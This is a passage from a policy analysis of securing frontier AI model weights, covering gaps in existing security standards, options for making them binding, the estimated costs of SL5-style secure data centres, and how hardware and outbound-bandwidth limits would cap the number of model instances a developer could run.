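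The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed standards including several from NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the auditing framework SOC 2. It concluded that they work well in the environments they were written for, but that none was designed for training AI models. Developers either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

The foundation found that existing standards don't adequately cover who may read or alter checkpoints, the portable copies of a model's current weights that the system saves regularly during a long training run so that it can resume after a failure. Standards also rely on a defender being able to inspect traffic as it passes certain points in the network, but the fast links between accelerators have no such points.

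The same gaps would have weakened the Diffusion Rule, since BIS built its conditions on FedRAMP High and NIST's general catalogue. On a literal reading, the rule would not have controlled a checkpoint saved just before a training run reached 10²⁶ operations, though it might be almost as capable as the finished model. The foundation proposes keeping the general catalogue and adding overlays for AI, as the SL5 Task Force did in its draft.

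NIST has started on this work with a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, which cites the White House AI Action Plan's call for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft is a joint effort with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that deals with advanced AI. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, and identifies where the threats differ. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026.

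Guo and Tomlinson intend SP 800-239 as groundwork for guidelines on the computing environment, which would probably become one part of a framework for the whole data centre. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, so even a finished framework would not bind them unless a law or contract required them to follow it.

The first binding standard is likely to be less strict than SL5. RAND's work on an SL3 standard is a more natural starting point for a regulator, because Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier companies were already moving towards that level. An SL3 rule could soon provide protection against insiders and organised criminals, but it would not lead to the shielded buildings and redesigned chips needed to defend against states.

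### Ways to make a standard binding

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares the main options. It draws on a study of seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The report found that a regime needs a capable organisation to lead it, security requirements, checks on compliance and a means of enforcement, and that regimes weak in any of these had more security gaps.

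The text of the Diffusion Rule provided for all four, but the rule lost political support before companies had to comply. The EU has a regulator and large fines, but its requirement is vague. The US standards work may eventually produce precise requirements, but it includes no means of enforcing them.

The strongest option Mitch and colleagues describe is an Act of Congress covering every developer of high-risk general-purpose models. A new institute in the Commerce Department would register models, sort them by risk and approve each developer's security plan. It would also inspect sites and have government teams try to break in. Developers would report on risk every quarter, and the law would protect employees who reported violations. A developer that failed to correct its faults could face rising penalties and eventually have to suspend operations, so approval would work much like a licence.

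Mitch and colleagues suggest that such a law mix prescriptive and outcome-based requirements. Prescriptive requirements specify a measure, such as a dedicated server, while outcome-based ones specify a result, such as keeping out a given class of attacker, and let the company choose how to achieve it. BIS's clause on dedicated devices was prescriptive, which made it easy to check but ruled out confidential computing. An outcome-based rule could allow better chips as they arrived, but the inspector would have to judge whether those chips could withstand an attack by a state.

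The government could require secure hosting through federal procurement without new legislation. It could refuse to buy AI services from any developer that lacks a security authorisation, perhaps by extending FedRAMP. Mitch and colleagues note that this would affect only companies that want federal business, and that very strict conditions might drive them away. A developer could also run a well-protected copy of a model for the government and leave other copies in ordinary data centres, so the contract would have to cover every copy to protect the weights.

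An industry body could certify its members instead. Companies might take the rules more seriously if they had helped to write them, and the rules would probably be more practical. But membership would be voluntary, so the body would be under pressure to keep its requirements lenient.

Mitch and colleagues also consider self-regulation with government help. They rate it lowest for security, but it includes two measures that don't require a mandate. The RAND team proposes giving developers more access to government vetting programmes, which could ease the vetting problem in the SL5 draft. Developers could also make more use of the government's penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its flaws.

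| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | High | High | Low |
| Condition of federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The ratings are RAND's informed judgements rather than measurements, since none of these regimes exists for AI security. Their order is still plausible, because companies have more freedom to decline with each step down the table.

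Export approval, which RAND's comparison does not include, has the advantage of a strong penalty, because a company that loses access to chips can't expand. Its main limitation is geographical. A developer could have avoided the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement by keeping its weights in the United States. That might have improved security against some threats, but American data centres are not necessarily built to withstand an attack by a state either.

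Insurance is a weaker possibility. IAPS suggests that a standard would let companies demonstrate their security to insurers, who could then charge less for a certified site or refuse to cover an uncertified one. But insurers price policies using past losses, and RAND could identify only one or two leaks of leading models by 2024. Much of the damage from a theft would also fall on people other than the developer, so IAPS expects companies to underinvest in security. A policy that covers only the developer's own losses would not change that.

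| Route | Who would have to comply | Consequence of falling short | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress, with approval required | All developers of high-risk models | Penalties, then suspension | Depends on Congress |
| Export approval | Companies sending chips or weights abroad | Loss of access to chips | Weights kept in the US |
| Federal procurement | Developers selling to the government | Loss of federal contracts | Copies that serve other customers |
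| Industry certification | Companies that join | Loss of the certificate | Companies that stay out |
| Insurance | Companies that want cover | Higher premiums or no cover | Harm to people outside the company |

A government could combine these routes by first writing a standard into its own contracts, then improving it with experience, and later making it a legal requirement. But only a statute could bind every American developer at every site, including developers that sell nothing to the government and keep their weights in the United States. Mitch and colleagues also expect a statute to impose the highest costs, and they would reserve it for a government that believes frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm.

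## What it would cost, and why the estimates are uncertain

The only public estimate of what it costs to protect a frontier model at SL5 is a round number without a breakdown, and there seems to be no public price for SL3 or SL4. The prices of ordinary data centres and SCIFs allow a rough estimate, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. On illustrative figures, security might add about 7 percent to the annual cost of a very large site if most things go well, and more than 70 percent if they don't. Neither figure includes delays or slower research.

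### The published figures

The SL5 total comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wants the US government to build full-scale SL5 data centres with private companies. The government would own them, and the project would need "tens of billions in funding". Nevo doesn't give the number or size of the sites, or say whether the sum includes the chips.

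An estimate of tens of billions of dollars probably includes the computing equipment. Based on figures from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, the equipment for an ordinary one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $30 billion. Tens of billions would therefore buy one or a few complete data centres, and the extra cost of security would be only part of that.

Other documents describe the work without estimating its cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that closing the gaps in weight security would take "substantial investments" in hardware, software, staff and buildings. RAND's summary of its secure inference design recommends that detailed design and prototyping begin. Thiergart and colleagues' overview of personnel security lists a vetting pipeline, continuous operations and legal work among the investments a company must make. The billion dollars in the definition of SL5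 is the attacker's budget, so it doesn't indicate what the defender must spend.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that moving from SL3 to SL5 for weights would take about 12 months with top-priority government help. Security professionals Dean polled at workshops broadly agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5, and there was some agreement that it would take more than six months even if that help were top-priority.

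Dean's forecast is much shorter than the roughly five years that RAND suggested in 2024 for developing what was missing. It assumes that a government has just discovered the theft of a leading model and that AI systems have superhuman hacking skills, so it is a poor guide to what a company could do alone today.

| Source | What the figure covers | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | Full-scale SL5 data centres, number unspecified | Tens of billions of dollars | No breakdown |
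| MIRI, 2026 | Parts for an enclosure that limits leaks from eight racks | $35,000 to $150,000 | Three-week study that assumes mass production |
| Dean, 2025 | Time from SL3 to SL5 for weights | About 12 months | Scenario forecast, informed by polls |
| RAND, 2024 | Time to develop what SL5 lacked | About five years | Expert judgement |

### What an ordinary data centre costs

In Epoch AI's model, a typical American data centre whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year. This includes running costs and an annual charge for upfront purchases, which makes it possible to compare chips that last a few years with a building that lasts much longer.

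The annual charge is a fixed fraction of the purchase price, based on how long the item lasts and the cost of capital. Epoch counts 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings.

The chips account for most of the total. Epoch's figure rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Ignoring interest, spreading a purchase over three years instead of seven raises the annual charge by 19 percent of the price. The $6 billion gap therefore implies about $30 billion of equipment, which costs a little over $7 billion a year at Epoch's rate of 0.24. That would be more than 80 percent of the total, though Epoch rounds its figures and the share could be closer to three-quarters. The examples that follow assume 80 percent.

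Electricity costs much less. Epoch's inputs for price, cooling and average use imply about $590 million a year, or 7 percent of the annual cost. That leaves perhaps 10 percent for construction, and at most about 20 percent.

### What secure construction adds

If construction is a share *s* of the total cost, and building securely multiplies that share by *m*, the total rises by *s*(*m* − 1). For example, if construction is 10 percent of the total and doubles, the total rises by 10 percent.

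The best published basis for *m* is an old one, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012). It helped Corps planners estimate the extra cost of a SCIF before it was designed. The planner starts with the price of an ordinary office building and adds a percentage for each feature. For a SCIF of at least 50,000 square feet in the United States, these additions total 70 percent without radio shielding and 140 percent with it.

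Guarding the construction site and watching the builders is charged separately, and adds another 80 to 130 percent of the office price, depending mainly on how serious the threat of spying is. In a worked example, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a new army headquarters needs $1.5 million of extra construction and $1.7 million of this security administration.

The table applies three of these multipliers to a data centre. The shares and the results are illustrative.

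| Secure construction | *m* | Total rises by, if *s* is 10% | Total rises by, if *s* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radio shielding, ordinary site supervision | 1.7 | 7% | 14% |
| Radio shielding, ordinary site supervision | 2.4 | 14% | 28% |
| Radio shielding, and the closest watch on the builders | 3.7 | 27% | 54% |

These results are probably too high, because a data centre costs far more per square foot than an office, and most of the difference pays for electrical and cooling equipment. Shielding a hall would not triple the price of equipment outside it, such as transformers. At 10 percent of Epoch's total, the building would cost about $6.5 billion to construct, or $6,500 per square foot if it had a million square feet of floor. The US Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) uses $503 per square foot for an ordinary office building in an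 example.

A better method is to apply the multiplier only to the price of an office-like shell. Suppose the site has 10,000 racks drawing 100 kilowatts each, and each rack needs 100 square feet of protected floor. With shielding and the closest monitoring of the builders, the premium is 2.7 times the shell price of $503 per square foot, or about $1,360 per square foot. The premium for the whole site, a million square feet, is $1.36 billion. This adds about $177 million a year, or 2 percent, to Epoch's total.

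Commercial SCIF prices are lower still. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and small or complex ones often at more than $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* gives an average range of $350 to $1,000. By these figures, a large SCIF costs about the same as an ordinary Defense Department office, which is odd. The commercial figures may mostly be for fitting out rooms in existing buildings, which would exclude the cost of the structure.

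Even at $2,000 per square foot, a million square feet would cost $2 billion, compared with roughly $30 billion for the computing equipment inside. The parts for MIRI's lighter enclosures would cost $44 million to $188 million for all 10,000 racks. This is the best evidence that security is cheap compared with hardware. A financial model from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, also supports this. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found that differences between countries in land and labour costs have little effect on a data centre's economics, because computing equipment makes up the large majority of the capital spending and costs about the same everywhere.

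The shell estimate could still be too low. It covers one layer of shielding, whereas the SL5 draft also calls for a shield around the racks. It also assumes that the cooling and power systems cost the same as before. If every pipe and cable entering the shield needs a special fitting, part of the $6,500 per square foot will rise too, and the estimate will move back towards the one in the table.

### Staff, slower chips and idle machines

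Security staff are the easiest running cost to estimate. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five employees, so twenty posts with two people each would need about 200. Repairs would require additional staff, about 11 full-time for 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a site in Texas was running about that many chips on a little over 200 megawatts, so a gigawatt site might need around 55 staff for repairs.

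If vetting, monitoring and data review brought the headcount to 500 people at $300,000 each, they would cost $150 million a year, or just under 2 percent of Epoch's total. These inputs are illustrative.

Data review may be the hardest of these jobs to budget for. The SL5 draft lets a company have its reviewers check either all the incoming data flagged by automated screening or only a sample of it. A cautious screening system flags more harmless data, so the company needs more reviewers. The draft also requires companies to invest in research on detecting malicious data, and nobody knows whether a solution exists or what it would cost.

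Confidential computing reduces each machine's output. With well-tuned inference software the loss is about 3 percent, which would cost about $260 million a year at Epoch's gigawatt site. A 20 percent loss would cost $2.1 billion a year. NVIDIA, which makes the chips, says the loss is greater for smaller units of work. Research may therefore lose more output than a busy inference service, because it involves many small and changing jobs.

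Idle machines could cost more than either. For example, a cloud company might keep its accelerators busy 60 percent of the time by renting them to many customers. If a dedicated-server rule reduced this to 40 percent, the company would need 1.5 times as many accelerators for the same work, which would raise its hardware cost per unit of output by half. If hardware is 80 percent of Epoch's total, the increase comes to $3.4 billion a year.

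The 60 and 40 percent are illustrative, and the loss should be much smaller for a large developer with a long queue of experiments. It can run them on the spare accelerators when fewer customers are awake, if the security rules allow research and customer work on the same machines. A small developer with one popular product and little research has less other work to run on idle accelerators, as does a government site that runs a finished model only when analysts send it documents.

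### The price of delay

A secure site might also open later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data centre over a twelve-year life and found that delay reduced that value more than any other outside factor they tested. They stress that much of the relevant data is secret and that the trends are more reliable than any single figure.

| Change to a 100-megawatt US site | Loss of value over its life |
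|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives removed | $338 million |

A one-year delay costs about 5.5 percent of the site's life-cycle value. Most of that comes from delayed revenue, which reaches nearly $200 million a month once the site runs at full capacity. The owner also earns no return during the delay on money already spent on construction. An AI developer that owns the site also has less computing power for training its next model while its rivals carry on.

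Shielding a data centre would cost less than opening it three months late, so a developer that spent an extra three months debating the design to save on shielding would lose money. A 100-megawatt site with 1,000 racks would need 125 of MIRI's eight-rack enclosures, at $4 million to $19 million in parts. A three-month delay would cost more than nine times the higher figure. The full SCIF premium from the earlier estimate would be about $136 million for 100,000 square feet, roughly the cost of opening two months late.

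Secure construction doesn't have to delay a data centre's opening if builders can finish the shielding while the owner waits for power. An American data centre takes about 24 months on average to get from approval to running chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and connecting it to enough electricity is often the slowest part. But the workers needed for the shielding may not be available. Plante Moran says that everyone working on a SCIF must be a US citizen and that some need higher clearances, which limits the choice of contractors. A company that did its own vetting would still need people who know how to build these rooms.

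Converting a working site is riskier because it can interrupt existing revenue. Closing a 100-megawatt site for a month would lose nearly $200 million in revenue, more than the SCIF premium for a new building of that size. This is a strong reason to settle the layout and shielding before the first chips arrive.

Governments could offset the cost of secure construction by offering fast-track reviews to data centres that are built securely. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest the same incentive for data centres that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. On their figures, opening three months earlier would be worth more to a 100-megawatt site than the $136 million premium, so the owner could gain overall without a subsidy.

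### Slower research

The hardest cost to measure is the work that researchers don't get done. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that many people in the field greatly underestimate it. The essay puts no number on the slowdown but explains where it would come from:

- Researchers would wait for permission to run experiments or use certain tools, and for someone to lift a security lock that had gone off by mistake.
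- Some experiments would be impossible, because their results might reveal too much about the weights.
- Fewer people could use the newest models, either to study them or to speed up their own work.
- Teams would share fewer ideas and results, and staff might enjoy the job less.

According to the essay, safety research could suffer more than other work because much of it consists of testing the most capable model available in many ways. Research into a model's internal workings would be especially difficult because it produces large amounts of data derived from the weights. The author still thinks companies should accept the slowdown, given how much harm a stolen model might do.

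The argument is plausible, but it rests on one person's judgement rather than a comparison of teams working under different rules. Much everyday experimentation could also continue in the SL5 draft's outer network, where researchers can run unreviewed code. Most of the burden would fall on people who study or modify the protected model.

In Dean's forecast, about 1,000 employees at the leading American company have access to its important research secrets in 2024, falling to around 100 by the end of 2027 as the company tightens security. Dean assumes that AI systems do most of the research by then, so the company can do without the people it shuts out. A company that imposed the same restrictions while it still depended on those people would lose far more.

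If security rules made research just 2 percent less productive, the loss would match the annual cost of the SCIF premium. This assumes that Epoch's gigawatt site, which costs $8.5 billion a year, does nothing but research. If the rules made that research 10 percent less productive, the company would have to spend another $940 million a year to get the same results. These figures cover only computing power, and leave out salaries and whatever the company loses by releasing its next model late.

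The competitive loss depends on who else has to follow the rules. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage, which is one reason to expect too little investment without outside intervention. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety plans, also calls strong security costly and expects companies to abandon their current security plans. If every American developer had to slow down equally, none would fall behind the others, but all would lose ground to foreign companies not bound by the rule.

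Nevo separates developing secure technology from using it. Designing better chips, training guards and building a pilot site need not slow research, and would let a developer or government act quickly later. Research slows when a company moves its researchers behind the air gap. A company could therefore pay for the preparation now and postpone the move, which is more expensive, until it had a model that justified it.

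### Which assumptions matter most

The table gives each part as an extra annual cost at Epoch's gigawatt site. Every row is an illustrative calculation. The row for delay is Carnegie's 100-megawatt result multiplied by ten and converted to an annual charge at Epoch's rate for buildings.

| Item | Assumption | Extra cost a year | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's enclosures | 1,250 groups of eight racks, parts only | $6–24 million | 0.1–0.3% |
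| SCIF building | $1,360 per square foot extra, a million square feet | $177 million | 2% |
| Security staff | 500 people at $300,000 | $150 million | 2% |
| Confidential computing | 3% less throughput | $260 million | 3% |
| Confidential computing | 20% less throughput | $2.1 billion | 25% |
| Delay | Opening one year late | $700 million | 8% |
| Slower research | 10% less productive | $940 million | 11% |
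| Idle machines | Use falls from 60% to 40% | $3.4 billion | 40% |

The favourable total of 7 percent combines the SCIF building, the staff and a 3 percent loss of throughput. The unfavourable total assumes a 20 percent loss of throughput and the fall in use. These two effects multiply, so the operator needs almost 1.9 times as many accelerators. The extra accelerators add about $6 billion a year, not including the cost of space to house them.

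On these figures, the strength of the shielding makes little difference to the total cost. Leaving it out and using the lightest supervision in the Corps of Engineers' guidance would save about $80 million a year. The scale of isolation matters more, because it affects how many square feet need protection and whether existing halls can qualify. A company that has to abandon a working site and build another will pay far more than a shield costs. Thiergart and colleagues say that the choice of construction rules depends on whether the company only wants to protect weights and encryption keys, or also wants to prevent sabotage and keep its research ideas secret. Protecting only weights and keys might need a guarded hall, while the broader aims could bring in offices and many more people.

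The cost of suitable chips is also uncertain, because commercial accelerators don't yet meet all of the SL5 requirements. A developer therefore can't buy a compliant site at any price today. If the first compliant chips are a generation behind the best ones, the developer will get less computing for its money. If a compliant chip did 30 percent less work for the same price, the same output would cost 43 percent more. That increase would be larger than everything in the table, including the cost of the idle machines.

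Experience with existing SCIFs doesn't settle these questions. The largest size category in the Corps of Engineers' guidance begins at 50,000 square feet, a twentieth of the floor area assumed for the gigawatt site. The guidance also expired in 2014. Area Development reported that US intelligence officials were revising their SCIF rules in 2025 and would probably add more protection against stray signals, so the price may have gone up.

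The military's current price data can't fill the gap either. In a guide from June, DoD (2026) bases each unit price on at least three recent contracts for the same type of building, and warns that the prices may not suit facilities with unique requirements. The prices also exclude cybersecurity and the installation of intrusion detection systems. DoD tells planners to add 30 percent for unresolved details when a design uses extremely complex or innovative technology. That allowance is sensible for an unusual laboratory, but nobody has built enough gigawatt SCIFs to know whether it would be enough for one.

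Good evidence supports the claim that walls, shielding and guards are cheap compared with hardware. Even if the SCIF premium were five times the estimate, it would add about 10 percent to the annual cost, which is less than the uncertainty due to how long ordinary chips last. The evidence that slowing work is the greater burden is good for delays in opening a site and weaker for research. But research would have to slow by only a few percent for the loss to exceed the cost of the building, and the restrictions in the SL5 draft are severe enough to make that likely.

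The pilots Nevo proposes would run models without training them. They would show what construction, staff and secure inference actually cost, but these already look affordable. To measure how much SL5 rules slow research, a developer would have to place a research team under them for several months and compare its output with that of a similar team working without them.

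## How secure hosting limits the number of instances

A rule on secure hosting can limit the use of a model in two ways. It confines the weights to certain buildings and machines, so a developer can load only as many copies as the accelerators there will hold (the hardware ceiling). If the rule also caps outgoing data, the copies can send out only so much text per second, no matter how many accelerators are running (the bandwidth ceiling). The lower ceiling determines how many users and agents the developer can serve.

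No developer has published the figures needed to calculate either ceiling for a real model, so the calculations here are illustrative. They use the earlier hypothetical model, which has a one-terabyte file and 100 streams per instance. Figures taken from a source are attributed in the text.

### The hardware ceiling

The number of instances follows from a simple division:

instances = compliant accelerators / accelerators per instance

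Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) says a 200-megawatt data centre is equivalent to about 2,000 high-density AI racks. At 72 accelerators per rack, the site has about 144,000 accelerators. If each instance needs eight accelerators and serves 100 streams, the site can hold about 18,000 instances and serve about 1.8 million streams. If the model is so large that one copy fills a rack, the site can hold about 2,000 instances.

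This figure is probably too high. Van Nieuwerburgh, in estimating the cost of such a site, assumes that only about 70 percent of its capacity goes to accelerators. That would allow about 100,000 accelerators, close to the number of chips Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported at the Texas site, and enough for 12,600 instances. The examples below use the higher figure because it is easier to follow.

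The maximum number of instances is proportional to the share of the hardware that complies. If a developer has 144,000 accelerators in various halls and only a tenth of them meet the rule, it can run 1,800 instances of the smaller model, with 180,000 streams in total, or 200 instances of the rack-sized one.

Not all of these accelerators can serve users, because training and research on the protected model also need secured hardware, as does some of the security work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference it covers. If all the monitoring had to run in the secured halls, 14,400 accelerators would support 1,500 instances instead of 1,800.

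Checking answers for hidden weights would take a further share of computing capacity. Rinberg and colleagues note that a model typically processes existing text 3 to 10 times as fast as it generates new text. Rerunning every answer on a trusted machine might therefore take between a tenth and a third of the computing used to produce it.

A developer that is short of instances can run more streams on each one, but answers will be slower. Memory also limits the number of streams. An instance running on eight accelerators with 190 gigabytes of memory each would have 1,520 gigabytes, of which the weights would take up 1,000. The remaining 520 gigabytes would give each of 100 streams about 5 gigabytes to store its conversation so far. With 200 streams, each would get half of that, which might be too little for an agent working through a large body of code.

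The wording of a rule can matter as much as the amount of hardware. A dedicated-server rule still lets a developer's customers share an instance, but a stricter rule might require a separate instance for each customer. Suppose 5,000 firms each use ten streams at a time. If they share, they need 500 instances on 4,000 accelerators. If each firm has its own instance, they need 5,000 instances on 40,000 accelerators, with nine-tenths of each instance's capacity unused.

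### How quickly secured capacity could grow

Building more data centres can raise the hardware limit on the number of instances. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the installed capacity of American data centres at about 50 gigawatts, with another 36 under construction, and cites plans that could add as much as 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032. If even half of the planned capacity is built, most of the capacity in 2032 will be in buildings that didn't exist at the start of 2026. A security rule could influence the design of many of these buildings if it were announced early enough, but if it took effect next year it would apply mainly to buildings designed without it.

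Securing a data centre is harder when the AI company doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they can't easily finance huge sites themselves and get much of their computing power through agreements with large cloud companies. Those companies lease some of their buildings from developers and investment funds. An AI company that wants thicker walls may therefore have to persuade a landlord with whom it has no contract.

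There is also little spare capacity to replace non-compliant sites. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Emberson and Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's inference capacity. If that is right, a developer that had to stop using nine-tenths of its hardware would not find enough spare secured machines elsewhere, especially if its rivals were looking for them too.

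### The bandwidth ceiling

A cap on outgoing data limits the number of streams:

streams = outbound limit / (tokens per second × bits per token × share of tokens that leave)

Rearranging the earlier theft-time formula gives the outbound limit. If stealing the one-terabyte file must take at least a year, outbound traffic can be at most 8 trillion bits divided by 31.5 million seconds, or about 254,000 bits per second.

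A stream that generates 50 tokens a second, at 17 bits each, uses 850 bits per second if all its text leaves the site. The limit then allows about 300 streams. Three instances on a total of 24 accelerators could produce that much text, so the site's other 143,976 accelerators would not increase the number of streams.

The same limit allows many more streams if most of the text stays inside, for example because the developer strips out the model's reasoning. If only 1 percent of tokens leave, it allows about 30,000 streams. Compressing the text that leaves also raises the number. The table uses the compression figures of 18 and 9 percent that Rinberg and colleagues measured on chat conversations. Its last column shows the result for a cautious developer, who sets the limit one-eighth as high in case a thief can shrink the weights to one bit each.

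| What leaves the enclave | Streams at 254,000 bits per second | Streams at 32,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| All text, uncompressed | 300 | 37 |
| All text, compressed to 18% | 1,700 | 210 |
| All text, compressed to 9% | 3,300 | 410 |
| 1% of text, uncompressed | 30,000 | 3,700 |
| 1% of text, compressed to 9% | 330,000 | 41,000 |

The number of instances depends most on the share of generated text that has to leave the data centre, which varies with the work. A chat assistant has to send the user its whole answer, but an agent that searches a large body of code for a flaw may need to send only a short description of what it found.

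Three hundred streams can serve far more than 300 people, because a stream is busy only while the model is answering. If each user receives ten 1,000-token answers a day, the limit would support about 129,000 users, or 1.4 million if the answers compress to 9 percent of their original size. These figures assume that requests arrive evenly around the clock. In practice, many users would have to wait at busy times.

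These numbers are small for a popular service. The limit allows 2.7 gigabytes out a day, whereas Rinberg and colleagues, citing RAND, say traffic in and out of inference data centres often reaches hundreds of gigabytes a day. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* identifies this as the main difficulty with the approach.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt hoped that a developer might still run a normal commercial service under such a limit. One reply to the post says a core assumption is that a company's total output is similar in size to the weights of its best model. That could be true of an expensive model with few users, but not of a mass-market product. A hundred million of the users in the example would receive about two terabytes of text a day, twice the size of the weights.

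A developer could set a much higher limit if it trusted its checks for hidden data. On a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues reduced what a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. A limit 200 times as high would allow 60,000 streams with all their text. But the developer would then rely on the checks to work against every attacker, and if they failed, the theft would take less than two days.

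### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

A count Anthropic released in September 2026 gives some idea of how many streams a frontier developer uses internally. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* gives the same number, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives over 30,000. All three articles rely on Anthropic's count.

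This matches the 30,000 streams in the table only by coincidence, because the 1 percent is an assumption. If all 30,000 agents generated 50 tokens a second and sent everything out uncompressed, they would need a connection of 25.5 million bits per second. A thief who controlled that connection could take the one-terabyte file in under four days.

Real agents spend much of their time waiting for programs or tests to finish. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If these 30,000 agents made all of them, each agent made one decision about every 80 seconds, and together they made about 370 a second.

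Under the one-year limit, agents could send out about 680 bits per decision, or 40 tokens, which is enough for a command to run a test. Compressing the output to 9 percent of its size would raise this to about 440 tokens, which might cover a short program. Under the cautious limit, agents would get 5 tokens per decision, or 55 with compression, and could do little more than choose from a list of preset options.

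An internal workforce of this size could therefore probably operate behind a one-year limit, with some care about what leaves the enclave. Agents that write a lot of code would be the hardest to accommodate, because the SL5 draft has them run their experiments in the outer network, so their code has to leave the enclave. The draft suggests that the protected model send out only a plan for weaker models to carry out, which would help.

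Hardware would be much less of a constraint. At 100 streams per instance, 30,000 agents need 300 instances and 2,400 accelerators, which fit in 34 racks. Even the developer with a tenth of its hardware in compliant halls would have six times as many racks there.

### Why more sites don't raise the bandwidth ceiling

A developer that reaches the hardware limit on instances can run more by securing another building. This doesn't raise the bandwidth limit, because a thief with access to several sites can take a different part of the model weights from each.

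If a developer opens ten enclaves, it has to divide the original limit among them to keep the full year of protection. Each enclave gets about 25,000 bits per second and 30 full-text streams, so the total is still 300 streams.

The developer could allow more if it were confident that nobody could break into all the sites. The SL5 draft bans direct links between enclaves, which makes it harder for an attacker to move from one to another. But the enclaves would probably run the same software on the same chips, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one may also let it into the others. A state that found such a flaw would have a strong incentive to attack all the enclaves at once.

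Other changes do raise the limit. A model with a file twice as large can have a limit twice as high. A developer that expects to replace its model after six months might accept six months of protection instead of a year, which also doubles the limit. Two entirely different models can each have their own limit, because half of each file is useless to a thief. Two slightly different versions of the same model should share one limit.

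Storing the weights at lower precision raises the number of instances the hardware can hold but lowers the number the bandwidth limit allows. At 4 bits per weight, the file shrinks to half a terabyte and fits on four accelerators, so the site can hold 36,000 instances instead of 18,000. But a smaller file is quicker to steal, so the bandwidth limit that would make theft take one year falls by half and allows only 150 full-text streams. A developer that already plans for a thief who can compress the weights to one bit each would see no change in its bandwidth limit.

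### Which ceiling is lower

Under a dedicated-server rule, the number of compliant machines limits the number of instances. The withdrawn BIS rule set no fixed cap on outgoing data, so a developer with enough compliant machines could have kept adding users. The number of instances might hardly fall for a large developer that already fills its machines with one model, but it would fall much further for a developer that rents from clouds where few machines comply.

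In an SL5 enclave, bandwidth is usually the limit. The table compares the two at the 200-megawatt site.

| Rule | Share of hardware that complies | Streams the hardware can serve | Streams the outbound limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated servers | All | 1.8 million | No fixed limit |
| Dedicated servers | A tenth | 180,000 | No fixed limit |
| SL5 enclave, all text leaves | All | 1.8 million | 300 |
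| SL5 enclave, 1% of text leaves | All | 1.8 million | 30,000 |
| SL5 enclave, 1% of text leaves | A tenth | 180,000 | 30,000 |

The two ceilings are equal when about one token in 6,000 leaves the enclave. At that ratio, an agent generating 50 tokens a second would work for almost a full day to produce a one-page report of 700 tokens. If only a tenth of the site complied, the ceilings would be equal at one token in 600, or one page after a little over two hours. Long research tasks might come close to these ratios, but conversations will not.

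Regardless of the cap, the streams in an SL5 enclave serve only the developer's own staff and agents, because the air gap prevents customers from connecting over the internet.

The bandwidth ceiling limits how much the protected model can communicate, so a developer would use the remaining accelerators for work that sends out hardly any data, such as training a model on one site or running experiments that agents carry out and evaluate within the enclave. This may be most of the work at a company automating its own research, but it is very little of the work at a company that sells answers.

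### How developers could adapt

A developer could keep its strongest model for internal use. Companies already do this to some extent, though not necessarily to protect the weights. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, benchmark scores for models it had not released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones. A strict hosting rule would give companies a reason to keep such models internal for longer, and perhaps never to sell some of them.

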